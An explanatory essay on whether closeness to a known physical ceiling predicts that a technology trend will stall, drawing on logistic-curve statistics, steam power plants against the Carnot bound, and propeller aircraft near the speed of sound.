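# Distance to a known physical ceiling as a sign that a technology trend will stall

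## What a known ceiling adds to a slowing trend

Technology forecasters try to estimate when an invention will arrive, how well it will perform and how fast people will adopt it. Forecasting became a structured discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily, according to the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). A common method is extrapolation, in which the forecaster plots past improvement and extends the line. This assumes that the causes of past improvement will continue, so the method is least useful when the trend begins to change.

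A slowdown may be the start of a lasting halt or only a lull. Gas-discharge lighting, which includes the fluorescent tube, did not improve for almost 20 years, and a competing technology, arc discharge, overtook it. A substantial improvement then put gas discharge back in front, according to the marketing researchers Sood and Tellis. Someone who wrote the technology off halfway through that period would have been wrong despite having a decade of flat data. Sood and Tellis think technologies usually behave this way, with many periods of no improvement and then a spurt. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) proposed a forecasting model called Step And Wait as an alternative to Moore's law and the standard growth curves. If long pauses are normal, a slowdown alone is weak evidence that progress has ended.

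Physics or mathematics can sometimes provide a second piece of evidence by showing how much further the technology could possibly improve.

- A *ceiling* is a value that a performance measure cannot pass, because of a law of nature or a theorem. No signal can cross the Atlantic faster than light would in a vacuum.
- A *conditional ceiling* holds only for a given material, design or operating condition. Light travels about a third slower in ordinary glass fibre than in a vacuum, so a glass cable has a lower speed limit of its own.
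- A *fitted ceiling* is an upper limit that an analyst infers only from the shape of past data, with no physical derivation: say, the 90 million at which a curve through ten years of phone subscriptions levels off.
- *Headroom* is the factor by which a measure could still improve before it reaches its ceiling. A signal in glass has a headroom of about 1.5 against light in a vacuum.
- A *slowdown* is any fall in the rate of improvement, whatever its cause and duration, and a *stall* is a lasting fall to near zero. The cruising speed of airliners rose for decades and then stalled.
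- A *bypass* is renewed progress towards the same goal through a design to which the old ceiling does not apply. Traders who wanted quicker links between Chicago and New York put up chains of microwave towers, because radio waves cross air at almost the full speed of light.

Headroom depends on the choice of measure. A machine that goes from 98% to 99% efficiency has gained one of the two percentage points it had left, but it has also halved its waste, and someone who pays for cooling may care only about the waste.

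### The logistic equation

The simplest equation that ties slowing to a ceiling is the logistic equation. Its solution is the logistic curve, an S-shape that grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at an upper limit. For a measure that grows over time, it reads:

relative growth = r(1 − y/K)

Relative growth is the yearly increase as a share of the present level, y. K is the upper limit, and r is the growth rate that the measure would have far below that limit. The rate r reflects everything else that affects growth, including money, the number of engineers and the difficulty of their problems. The bracket is the fraction of K that the technology has yet to cover. It is close to 1 at the bottom of the curve, one half at the midpoint and zero at the top.

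If a measure stands at 20 and its growth has fallen from 30% to 24% a year, one possible explanation is a ceiling of 100. Growth should then be 1 − 20/100 = 0.8 times the original 30%, which is 24%. The ceiling accounts for the whole slowdown, with r unchanged, and the measure can still grow by a factor of 5. Another possible explanation is a ceiling of 1,000 combined with a fall in r. The multiplier is then 0.98, so the ceiling alone would have lowered growth only to 29.4%. For growth to be 24%, r must have fallen to about 24.5%, perhaps because a funder cut the budget. In this case the measure can still grow by a factor of 50.

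Both explanations fit the present exactly. Their futures separate slowly at first (the rates here compound continuously, and r stays where it now is):

| Years from now | Level if K = 100 | Growth if K = 100 | Level if K = 1,000 | Growth if K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24% | 20 | 24% |
| 2 | 31 | 21% | 32 | 24% |
| 5 | 53 | 14% | 65 | 23% |
| 10 | 83 | 5% | 191 | 20% |

After two years the levels differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. The difference is obvious after ten years, but by then the forecast is no longer useful.

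Outside knowledge of K can settle the matter at the start, when the series alone cannot. If engineers can derive a ceiling of 100, the slowdown is as large as the equation predicts, and restoring the budget would not bring back the old pace for long. If they can derive a ceiling of 1,000, then 5.4 of the 6 lost percentage points have some other cause, which may be reversible. Spending records would also help, but r falls when the remaining problems get harder too, and spending records don't show that.

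Even when a theorem gives the exact ceiling, K, it may not determine the path towards it, and no physical law requires an engine or a chip to slow down along a smooth logistic curve. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who by his own count has fitted well over 15,000 such curves, considers a logistic natural where something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, also accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve as grounds for using one. Adopters of a product arguably multiply, since each can persuade others, but percentage points of efficiency do not. For performance measures, the logistic is a convenient approximation, and a technology could in principle keep improving at full pace until it has almost reached the ceiling.

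### Why early data cannot pin down K

The worked example flattered the forecaster, who knew the original growth rate without error. With real data one has to estimate r and K together, and far below the ceiling this barely works. Written out over time, the logistic curve is

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t is time and t₀ is the moment at which the measure reaches half of K. Early on, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly counts, and the formula shrinks to y ≈ K·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(r·t). That is plain exponential growth. K and t₀ now appear only as a product, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Double the ceiling, move the midpoint later by ln 2/r (2.3 years when r is 30%), and the early curve stays where it was. Even a tenfold higher ceiling takes a shift of only 7.7 years.

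Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on forecasting energy technologies, measured the error this ambiguity causes. He generated artificial histories from logistic curves with a known ceiling, added random noise, hid the later part and fitted a curve to the rest. Each history had 50 annual observations and a growth rate of 0.3 a year, and he generated 10,000 for each stage of progress. The fits recovered the growth rate well but underestimated the ceiling. With 5% of the curve visible, the median fitted ceiling was about 0.4 of the true one, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 0.55. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve.

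Those figures come from a fitting method matched to the noise in the simulation. Ordinary non-linear least squares, which many analysts would try first, gave a closer median of 0.7 of the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true value. The downward bias persisted when Wagenvoort changed the noise and when he replaced the logistic with the Gompertz curve, an asymmetric S-curve that grows fastest in absolute terms at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%.

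An analyst who fits an S-curve to a young technology will typically find a ceiling not far above the current level, whether or not one exists there. In the worked example, a measure at 20 has covered 20% of its curve if K is 100 and 2% if K is 1,000, and both positions are within the range where the estimate is biased.

Wagenvoort proposes a correction, a form of parametric bootstrap, which means that he uses simulated data to learn how wrong an estimator tends to be:

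1. Fit the curve to the real data and keep the estimates of growth rate and noise, which are roughly trustworthy.
2. Simulate many histories with that growth rate and noise and an arbitrary but known ceiling, cut them off at various stages, and fit each one.
3. Record the average ratio of fitted to true ceiling at each stage.
4. Work out which stage the real data resemble, from the gap between the last observation and the estimated midpoint, and divide the fitted ceiling by the ratio for that stage.

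In simulations with 5% of the curve visible, the correction brought the median estimate close to the true ceiling, though the middle half of the estimates still ranged from about 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value. The correction requires moderate noise that scales with the curve, and enough data points. His own applications don't fit these conditions well. For solar power, he projects about 9,000 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, roughly five times the 2024 level. But the solar data are about five times as noisy as his baseline simulations, and he offers the figure more as a demonstration of the method than as a forecast.

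The correction assumes that the data follow one S-curve without a structural break, and a budget cut that lowers r halfway through is such a break. The method can therefore correct the bias in a fitted ceiling when effort has held steady, but it cannot be used to tell whether effort has held steady, which a forecaster looking at a slowdown needs to know first. Wagenvoort's material also concerns adoption, the number of panels or electric cars in use. The statistical argument applies to performance measures only as far as they follow the same kind of curve.

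Older simulations indicate when fitting starts to work. Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, reports a study with Alain Debecker that ran some 35,000 fits on artificial data. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (Looking back in 2007, Modis put the confidence at 95%.) That precision is useful, but a technology halfway up its curve has a headroom of two at most, so the fit becomes dependable only after most of the orders of magnitude have been passed.

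The accuracy condition is hard to meet. When Modis returned to the US figures for AIDS victims after ten years, he found that the old data had been revised, with some values changed by up to 80%. He also warns that fitting programs are "generally biased toward a low ceiling". He recommends running several fits with different weights on the data and keeping the highest answer that seems reasonable. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low a decade later. The error was within the expected range, as he points out, but it was also in the direction of the bias he warns about.

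A fitted ceiling has some value, but it mostly restates the slowdown. It cannot independently confirm a stall, because it is estimated from the same few data points that show the slowdown. This problem now affects logistic curves fitted to AI time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate) and the equally good but conflicting formulas for how a language model's prediction error falls with scale.

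### Foster's advice and the claim under test

In *Innovation* (1986), Richard Foster, a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, urged managers to find out what a technology's limit is, and how close they already are to it, before investing more in the technology. He drew his S-curves with effort instead of years on the horizontal axis, which removes part of the ambiguity in the worked example. A budget cut slows progress per year but need not slow progress per dollar, whereas an approaching ceiling slows both.

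Foster argued that a firm near a limit should keep its goal but move to another technology before a competitor does. One reviewer of his book *Innovation* (1986) took its main lesson to be that big companies must learn to cannibalise their own products almost ruthlessly. In the terms above, Foster was writing mainly about conditional ceilings and bypasses. His advice concerns individual designs, which can stall while customers keep getting better performance from their successors.

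This suggests that slowing and small headroom together predict a stall better than slowing alone, a claim we can test against history. The ceiling used to measure headroom has to come from physics or mathematics, because one fitted to the trend's own data would make the claim nearly circular.

Bayes' rule shows what the claim needs in order to be true. Take all technologies that have slowed down, some of which will stall while the rest are in a lull. Learning that one of them has little headroom changes the odds like this:

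new odds of a stall = old odds × (share of stalls with small headroom ÷ share of lulls with small headroom)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of slowdowns are stalls and half are lulls, and that headroom was small in 60% of the stalls and 20% of the lulls. A slowdown with small headroom then has a 75% probability of being a stall, up from 50%. If headroom was also small in 60% of the lulls, the probability would stay at 50% and knowing the ceiling would add nothing. A list of stalls near famous limits therefore cannot establish that small headroom signals a stall. People tend to remember those cases because the technology stopped there, but the comparison also needs technologies that slowed close to a ceiling and then sped up again.

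Cases would support the claim if engineers knew the ceiling before the trend flattened, growth slowed as the trend approached the ceiling, and extra money failed to restore growth. Trends that slowed far from their ceilings should also have recovered more often than trends that slowed near them.

Several findings would count against the idea that a technology is more likely to stall when it has little headroom, meaning distance to a known physical ceiling. Technologies might stall just as often far below any ceiling, because costs rose or buyers lost interest. The relevant ceiling might have become clear only in hindsight, or experts might have confidently announced a limit and later had to raise it. In either case, a forecaster at the time would have had no usable headroom figure. Engineers might also bypass ceilings so often that small headroom rarely held up progress for long. Frequent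 bypasses would weaken a forecast about the goal, such as carrying passengers faster, much more than one about the design, such as the speed of propeller aircraft, so a fair test has to state beforehand which it is about.

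## Steam power plants and the Carnot bound

A heat engine takes in heat at a high temperature, turns part of it into work and releases the rest at a lower temperature. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than a reversible one, an idealised engine that could run backwards without loss. Steam engineers therefore had a ceiling on efficiency derived from physics more than a century before efficiency gains at American power plants stopped, around 1960.

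The modern proof works by contradiction. Suppose a reversible engine turns 40% of its heat into work, and another engine turns 50% into work between the same temperatures. The second engine takes 100 joules from the hot side, does 50 joules of work and releases 50 joules to the cold side. That work can drive the reversible engine backwards, as a heat pump, which takes 75 joules from the cold side and delivers 125 to the hot side. Together the two machines would move 25 joules from cold to hot with no outside work. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics, so the 50% engine cannot exist.

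Physicists who came after Carnot put the limit into a formula:

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tc/Th

The Carnot bound on efficiency is 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc is the temperature at which the engine releases heat and Th is the temperature at which it takes heat in, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). For steam at 565 °C and heat released at 30 °C, the bound is 1 − 303/838, or about 64%. For a gas turbine firing near 1,600 °C, it is 1 − 303/1,873, or about 84%.

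Plant designers can do little about Tc, because the local river, sea or air sets it. They can raise Th, but each added degree raises the bound by less. Going from 260 °C to 565 °C lifts the bound from 43% to 64%, but another 305 degrees would lift it only to 73%.

The theorem holds for every material and design, but the bound it gives depends on Th, which is limited by what the metal can withstand. A coal flame burns at around 2,000 °C, which would give a bound of about 87%, but the steam has to stay far cooler because steel tubes contain it. The 64% ceiling therefore depends on the alloys used, and better ones can raise it.

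### From pumping engines to power stations

Thomas Newcomen's engines, which pumped water out of mines from the early eighteenth century, turned about 0.5% of the coal's heat into work. Later engineers compared pumping engines by their "duty", the foot-pounds of work they did per bushel (94 pounds) of coal. A bushel of good coal holds roughly 1,000 million foot-pounds of heat, so a duty of 10 million is about 1% efficiency. James Watt's early engines had a duty of 20 million and his later ones over 30 million. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, engineers used steam at higher pressure and let it expand in the cylinder, and by about 1830 their best engine reached almost 80 million, or 8%. The Cornish engine seems to have reached its practical limits by the mid-1840s, probably because the forces at higher pressures broke the machinery.

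Electricity generation started at a lower efficiency. Thomas Edison's 1882 power station converted 2.5% of its fuel's energy into electricity, according to Hirsh and Sovacool in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*. The efficiency of the best American plants burning powdered coal then rose from 8% in 1900 to 40% in 1960, according to Yeh and Rubin (2007) in *A centurial history of technological change and learning curves*. They credit stronger metals for much of the gain. For example, boiler tubing that became available in the mid-1930s allowed steam at 496 °C and an efficiency of 26%.

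The table compares the best efficiency of each period with the Carnot bound for the hottest steam or gas then in use, assuming every engine releases heat at 30 °C.

| Engine | Best efficiency | Hot temperature | Carnot bound | Share of bound reached | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watt, late 18th century | 3% | 100 °C | 19% | 16% | 6.3 |
| Cornish, about 1830 | 8% | 148 °C | 28% | 29% | 3.5 |
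| US steam plant, 1900 | 8% | 260 °C | 43% | 19% | 5.4 |
| US steam plant, mid-1930s | 26% | 496 °C | 61% | 43% | 2.3 |
| US steam plant, 1960 | 40% | 621 °C | 66% | 61% | 1.7 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant, now | 62–64% | 1,600 °C | 84% | 74–76% | 1.3 |

The last row makes the gas plant look somewhat better than it should, because the gas figures and the American coal figures count a fuel's heat differently. The American coal figures use the higher heating value, which counts all the heat in the fuel, including the part that leaves as water vapour. The gas figures use the lower heating value, which leaves that part out and can raise the quoted efficiency of the same plant by up to a tenth. American engineers traditionally use the higher value, while Europeans and the Japanese usually use the lower.

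Between 1900 and 1960, the efficiency of steam power plants rose by a factor of five. Hotter steam raised the Carnot bound by a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of 3.3 came from plants getting closer to the bound. They could not repeat that second gain, because by 1960 the bound was only 1.7 times their efficiency. This is limited evidence that closeness to a bound predicts a stall, since the Cornish engine stalled when the bound was still 3.5 times its efficiency.

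### The American stall

Utilities usually record efficiency as heat rate, the fuel energy a plant needs to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2023). A lower heat rate means a more efficient plant. A kilowatt-hour is 3,412 British thermal units (Btu), so a 40% efficient plant has a heat rate of about 8,500 Btu per kilowatt-hour and a 33% efficient plant about 10,300.

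The push to 40% efficiency relied on supercritical steam. Above about 220 bar, water turns into steam gradually instead of boiling. After a study in 1952–53, the utility American Gas and Electric decided on a 125-megawatt supercritical unit, Philo 6 in Ohio. It entered commercial operation on 1 August 1957 as the first of its kind, according to *Philo 6 Steam-Electric Generating Unit*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Eddystone 1 in Pennsylvania followed in 1959, and the 40% figure for 1960 comes from that plant.

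Other utilities quickly followed, committing to nearly 11,000 megawatts of large units in 1962 and 1963. They chose supercritical steam for 70% of that capacity, typically at 621 °C and 310 bar. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, as Yeh and Rubin recount, boiler tubes in these units began to suffer metal fatigue and creep (slow stretching under heat and load). Scale came off the boiler walls and wore away the boiler and the turbine nozzles. American coal, high in sulphur and sodium, made these problems worse. The plants broke down more often and cost more to run, and metallurgists had no remedy at the time.

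Utilities gradually went back to cooler steam at lower pressure. Supercritical units still made up 63% of new coal capacity in 1970–74, but by the early 1980s American utilities had essentially stopped building them. The best new plants were then only 37–38% efficient, while the average American coal plant stayed at 33–34%, about half the Carnot bound for 565 °C steam.

The historian Richard Hirsh calls this halt "technological stasis". He and Sovacool write that some plants reached 40% efficiency but were so unreliable that managers stopped ordering them. Plants also stopped getting bigger. Units above 1,000 megawatts suffered distorted turbine blades and furnace trouble, so utilities settled for smaller ones. Carnot's theorem does not limit the size of a power plant, so it cannot explain at least this part of the stasis.

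The managers' choice made commercial sense. Going from 38% to 40% efficiency saves 5% of the fuel, and a few extra weeks of breakdowns can easily cost more than that. Lee and Loftness (1987) report in *Managing Electrotechnology Innovation in the USA* that, of the two dominant turbine makers, Westinghouse claimed leadership in efficiency and General Electric in reliability. General Electric held two thirds of the market for a long time. According to one sales brochure, a customer could not afford to take a rival's turbine for free if it was available a few percent less of the time.

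Other causes were unrelated to the turbine. Demand for new capacity weakened in the late 1970s, which favoured smaller plants. Supercritical steam offers less benefit in plants of that size. New environmental rules required scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the flue gas and consume some of the plant's power.

*Forward into the Past* (1992), an economic study of nearly all US fossil-fuelled capacity from 1948 to 1987, found that fuel efficiency rose rapidly until the late 1960s. The best plant's efficiency had already peaked in 1960. The industry average can keep rising for years after the best plants stop improving, because owners replace old units with newer ones. A forecaster who watched only that average would have noticed the stall several years late.

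### Whether the plants had run out of room

Steam plants fall short of the steam cycle's own limit, which is lower than the Carnot bound because water enters the boiler well below its final temperature and takes in much of its heat on the way up. *Steam Turbine—Quo Vadis?*, a 2021 review by Gülen, calculates the losses for a modern plant with steam at 595 °C and surroundings at 15 °C. The Carnot bound is 66.8%, but the steam takes in its heat at an average of 402 °C, which lowers the limit to 57.3%. Friction, leaks and pumps bring the figure down to 46.8%, boiler losses to 43.1% and the plant's remaining equipment to 42.3%.

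Eddystone's 40% efficiency is about 42% on the lower heating value basis that Gülen uses. That is a little over 70% of the steam-cycle limit of 57–59%, which left headroom of a factor of about 1.4, much less than in 1900.

American plants had not exhausted the steam cycle when their efficiency stalled, since later plants elsewhere did better. In the 1990s, utilities in Japan, Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands reached 42–44% with supercritical coal plants, on the same basis as Eddystone's 40%. According to Gülen, the most efficient conventional steam plant is Nordjylland 3 in Denmark, which opened in 1998 and achieves 47% on a lower-heating-value basis. Its steam enters the turbine at 582 °C and 290 bar, which is cooler and at lower pressure than in the American supercritical units of the early 1960s. The Danish plant is more efficient mainly because it has smaller losses, but also because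 cold seawater lowers the temperature at which it rejects heat.

Plant efficiency in the United States hardly changed. The John W. Turk plant in Arkansas, possibly the only American plant now running with steam at around 600 °C, has a heat rate of 8,730 Btu per kilowatt-hour, which is an efficiency of 39%. That is slightly worse than Eddystone in 1960, though a modern plant also has to power its pollution controls.

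Steam temperature has stalled more completely than efficiency. The best coal plants use steam at roughly 580–620 °C, no hotter than American units used sixty years ago. In 2007 Yeh and Rubin reported an expectation that nickel alloys would take steam beyond 760 °C, and efficiency beyond 45%, within a decade. Fourteen years later Gülen still listed plants at 700 °C as a future technology. The price and endurance of metal limit steam temperature; with a flame at 2,000 °C, thermodynamics would allow steam hotter than 620 °C. Raising the pressure instead yields diminishing efficiency gains, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, and requires thicker pipes and casings, which cost more and tolerate changes in output less well.

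### Combined-cycle plants

A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and sends the hot gas straight through the blades. Because the heat doesn't have to pass through a boiler tube, the working fluid can be far hotter than steam in a pipe. Engineers protect the blades from the heat with ceramic coatings, alloys cast as a single crystal, and internal cooling, but cooling air that leaks into the gas lowers its temperature. According to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Modern Gas Turbine Combined Cycle*, air-cooled machines lose around 110 °C this way before the gas reaches the first rotating blades, while General Electric's H-System, which cools its blades with steam in a closed loop, loses about 45 °C.

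The exhaust gas is still at around 650 °C, hot enough to run a steam plant. A combined-cycle plant does exactly this, and its efficiency is approximately

g + (1 − g) × s

where g is the efficiency of the gas turbine and s is the share of the exhaust energy that the steam part turns into electricity. For the latest large turbines Gülen puts s at about 38%. If g is 43%, the total is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.38, or about 65%, and slightly less after the plant has powered its own equipment. Neither machine is remarkable alone. The gain comes from using the same heat twice, over a temperature range that no steam boiler can cover.

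In the mid-1990s, the *Mechanical Engineering* article *Breaking the thermal efficiency barrier* presented the H turbine as the first combined-cycle technology to pass 60% efficiency. Goshen College's *The Rankine cycle* puts the current best at 62%, with 64% within reach. Turbomachinery Magazine estimates that today's technology achieves about three quarters of the theoretical maximum, which agrees with the last row of the table.

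Combining two ordinary machines at a higher temperature fully bypassed the steam cycle's limit, which was under 60%. It also raised the Carnot bound from 66% to 84%, though no plant has yet exceeded 66%. An ideal engine running on 621 °C steam would still be more efficient than every power station in operation, but nobody knows how to build one, and the combined machines proved easier to build.

The gas turbine, which later overtook boilers and steam turbines, came from outside the steam industry. According to Lee and Loftness, the US government paid for gas-turbine research for aircraft in the 1950s, and the first generating plants based on that research arrived in 1961. Utilities were slow to accept these plants, even for hours of peak demand. A forecaster who studied only boilers and steam turbines at the time of the stall would probably have missed the gas turbine.

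### What a forecaster could have inferred in 1960

Engineers knew about the limit in advance. They had Carnot's theorem and detailed studies of real plants. For example, *The present practical limits of power station efficiency* (Burge, 1933) separated the effects of steam conditions, feed-water heating and the efficiency of individual components. A forecaster in 1960 could have calculated on one page how much room for improvement remained.

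The efficiency of the best steam plants had grown by an average of 2.7% a year since 1900. At that pace it would have reached the Carnot bound for 621 °C steam in about 1979, and the tighter steam-cycle limit several years earlier. Anyone who expected the trend to last until 1980 was therefore assuming either much hotter steam or a different kind of plant.

The same calculation would not have predicted the date of the stall. At 61% of the Carnot bound, the logistic equation gives growth at 39% of the unconstrained rate, or almost 30% if the steam-cycle limit is used instead. Efficiency at the best new American plants instead stopped rising and then fell. Extra spending also restored progress, which it should not have done if the ceiling were to blame. European and Japanese utilities, which paid more for coal, found more efficient plants worth the money and got them.

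The behaviour of alloys over years of service stopped the Americans, and nobody had a reliable figure for it beforehand. When the first supercritical units started up, most engineers believed that fuel savings would pay for the special metals. Hirsh, in his 1989 book *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry*, argues that after decades of steady success, most managers failed to recognise how serious the technical problems were, or did not want to believe it. Carnot's theorem, which they had known all along, gave them no reason to expect corroded tubes.

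Carnot's bound was a better guide to how much steam plants could still improve. In 1960 it allowed their efficiency to rise by a further factor of 1.7, and the steam-cycle limit allowed about 1.4. Since then the efficiency of the best steam plant has risen by a factor of only about 1.1, as a forecast of little further progress would have predicted. The same forecast would have been wrong for power generation as a whole, because the combined cycle has raised the best fuel-to-electricity efficiency by a factor of about 1.5.

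Combined-cycle plants are now closer to their own bound than Eddystone was to its in 1960. According to Gülen, the steam half of these plants is already improving in ever smaller and more expensive steps. Further increases in firing temperature would also raise the Carnot bound by less than earlier ones did. Going from 1,600 °C to 1,700 °C would add less than one percentage point.

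## Aircraft and the sound barrier

The speed of sound is a narrower limit than Carnot's bound, which applies to every heat engine, whatever its design. Propellers become inefficient near the speed of sound, and the fastest piston aircraft have gained little speed since 1939, but aircraft with other engines can exceed it. Airliners have still stayed just below it, mostly because flying faster costs too much.

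### Air near Mach 1

An aircraft pushes on the air ahead of it, creating pressure pulses that travel forward at the speed of sound. That speed is about 340 metres per second (1,225 km/h) in air at 15 °C, and about 295 metres per second in the much colder air where airliners cruise. An aircraft's Mach number is the ratio of its speed to the local speed of sound. At low Mach numbers, the pulses travel far ahead of the aircraft, and the air starts to move aside before the wing arrives. Closer to Mach 1, the pulses bunch together, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission explains, and at Mach 1 they merge into a shock wave, an almost instantaneous jump in pressure.

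The problems start before the aircraft reaches Mach 1. Air speeds up as it passes over a curved wing, so some of it may already be supersonic when the aircraft is flying at, say, Mach 0.75. A shock wave forms where this air slows down again. The shock turns some of the air's motion into heat, which adds drag, and it can separate the airflow from the wing behind it, which adds more drag and weakens the controls. The drag coefficient (drag after allowing for speed, size and air density) can double or triple within a few tenths of a Mach number. It peaks near Mach 1 and then falls.

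The mathematics of the time made the sound barrier look worse than it was. Engineers allowed for the compression of air by multiplying the pressures on a wing by 1/√(1 − M²), where M is the Mach number. This factor is 1.25 at Mach 0.6, 2.3 at Mach 0.9 and infinite at Mach 1. But its derivation assumes that the wing disturbs the air only slightly, which is false near Mach 1, so the infinity comes from the approximation and the real pressures stay finite.

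In 1935 the British aerodynamicist W. F. Hilton told a reporter that a wing's resistance shoots up like a barrier near the speed of sound, and newspapers shortened this to "the sound barrier". Shells and rifle bullets had been supersonic for decades, so anyone who had worked with artillery knew that objects could pass Mach 1, but some people took the phrase literally and thought that no aircraft could.

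### The propeller limit

A propeller runs into the problem earlier than the rest of the aircraft, because its blades move forward with the aircraft and also rotate. The speed of the blade tip through the air is

tip speed = √(V² + (πnD)²)

where V is the aircraft's forward speed, n the number of turns per second and D the propeller's diameter. The tips of a 3-metre propeller turning 1,800 times a minute already move at 283 metres per second when the aircraft is standing still. They reach the speed of sound at sea level when it flies at 680 km/h. Beyond that, shock waves spread along the blades, and more and more of the engine's power goes into heat and noise instead of thrust.

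Turning the same propeller more slowly raises the airspeed at which its tips reach Mach 1, to about 1,020 km/h at 1,200 turns a minute. But a slower propeller has to absorb the same power in fewer turns, so it needs larger or more numerous blades and a heavier gearbox. Time magazine reported that the designers of the B-29 bomber geared its 16-foot propellers down to a third of engine speed to avoid trouble at the tips.

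The ceiling therefore depends on the propeller's size and rotation speed. It is also not absolute, because a blade with a supersonic tip still produces thrust, though inefficiently. Early engineers were not sure that it would. *Air Reactions to Objects Moving at Rates Above the Velocity of Sound*, which examined both propellers and projectiles, describes a general tradition in the profession that propellers would meet a physical limit when their tips reached about the speed of sound, by analogy with cavitation in ships' propellers.

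Speed records show how hard the limit was in practice. In 1913 the world record was 204 km/h. On 26 April 1939 Fritz Wendel flew a Messerschmitt Me 209 at 755.14 km/h over a 3-kilometre course, according to *Fritz Wendel (GER)*, a record entry from the world air sports federation (FAI). The record had risen by an average of slightly over 5% a year. A rival Heinkel had reached 746 km/h a month before Wendel's flight.

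The 1939 speed record for piston aircraft stood for 30 years. Piston fighters were developed to their limits during the Second World War, and afterwards pilots repeatedly tried to beat the record in stripped-down fighters, as Kaiserslautern American's *The most impressive record* recounts. Darryl Greenamyer broke it in August 1969 in a modified Grumman Bearcat, at about 777 km/h, a gain of 3%. Another modified Bearcat reached 850 km/h in 1989, 13% above the 1939 record.

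More power had added surprisingly little speed. The Me 209's engine could briefly produce 2,300 horsepower, according to the Polish Aviation Museum's *Messerschmitt Me 209 V1*, and the engine in Greenamyer's Bearcat produced 3,100. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it with the cube, so 35% more power should have made the same aircraft about 10% faster. The comparison is rough because the Bearcat was larger and had more drag, but the cube law would have slowed the speed gains of piston aircraft even if their propellers had worked perfectly.

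Part of this stall also came from reduced effort, because after 1945 air forces had little reason to pay for faster piston aircraft, and the later record attempts were private projects. The gas turbine offers a partial check on this explanation, since it gave propellers far more power and governments were keen to fund it. The Soviet Tu-114, an airliner with turbine-driven propellers, set a record of 877 km/h in 1960, only 16% above Wendel's speed. That was about Mach 0.8 at its altitude, so propeller aircraft still fell well short of Mach 1 even with ample power and funding.

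### Constant's presumptive anomaly

Engineers began work on the replacement long before any of this showed in the records. The historian Edward Constant, in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), called their reason a *presumptive anomaly*. He argued that engineers sometimes abandon a design that works and is still improving because they have scientific grounds to expect that it will fail under future conditions, or that a very different design will do much better.

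Constant thought that by about 1930 aerodynamics gave two grounds for seeking a replacement for the propeller. Theory indicated that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly far faster than existing ones, at speeds where a propeller would lose efficiency. It also indicated that compressors and turbines with properly shaped blades could be much more efficient than those engineers had built until then. The second point matters as much as the first, because knowing that the propeller would fail was not much use without something to replace it.

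In his 1928 term thesis, Royal Air Force cadet Frank Whittle expected aircraft speeds to rise rapidly, but only at great height, where thin air offers less resistance, according to HistoryNet. Piston engines and propellers lose efficiency with height, so they would eventually limit both speed and altitude. By 1935 he was telling a potential backer that "reciprocating engines are exhausted", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Jet Engine Race . . . And How We Lost*. He was then proposing an engine for flight at 500 miles per hour (805 km/h) at 69,000 feet, faster than the record at the time and far higher than a piston aircraft could usefully fly.

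Whittle was too pessimistic about the piston engine. He wanted a turbine to produce 2,000 horsepower because he thought a piston engine would become too complicated before it reached that figure, but the Me 209's engine briefly exceeded it within four years. He was right to be pessimistic about combining a piston engine with a propeller in thin air. A forecaster who relied only on his view of the engine would have predicted the stall too early and for the wrong reason.

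The German engineer Hans von Ohain developed a working jet engine independently, and the first jet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, flew on 27 August 1939 (*The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006). That was four months after Wendel's record. The piston data still showed no stall by then, because the last two points on the chart were both new records.

The aircraft case is better evidence than the steam plants that knowing a limit is useful. Engineers used theory to predict where the existing design would fail, acted on the prediction, and were broadly right. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, though, because Constant was writing a history of the turbojet, a revolution that succeeded, and had no reason to count engineers who wrongly predicted that some other design would fail.

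### Past the speed of sound

A turbojet is a gas turbine that pushes the aircraft forward by driving its exhaust out at the back. It avoids the propeller limit because its blades sit inside a duct, and the intake slows the incoming air before it reaches them. An engine that delivers a fixed power to a propeller produces less thrust the faster it goes, since thrust equals power times the propeller's efficiency divided by speed, whereas a turbojet's thrust stays roughly constant over a wide range of speeds. Time's *More Power to You* reported that, with the new engine, "the old speed ceilings are off".

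Aircraft also needed swept wings. To a first approximation, when shock waves form depends only on the part of the airflow perpendicular to the wing's leading edge. If the wing is swept back by 35 degrees, that part is 82% of the flight speed, so a wing flying at Mach 0.85 behaves roughly as a straight one would at Mach 0.70. Aircraft could therefore fly considerably faster before drag rose steeply.

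On 14 October 1947 the American test pilot Chuck Yeager reached Mach 1.06, about 1,130 km/h, in the Bell X-1, a rocket plane with thin, straight wings. A bomber carried it up and released it, and its rocket pushed it through the region of high drag. The flight disproved the idea that controlled flight past Mach 1 was impossible, but the X-1 was not a model for practical aircraft. Within a few years, jet fighters with swept wings were flying supersonically in level flight.

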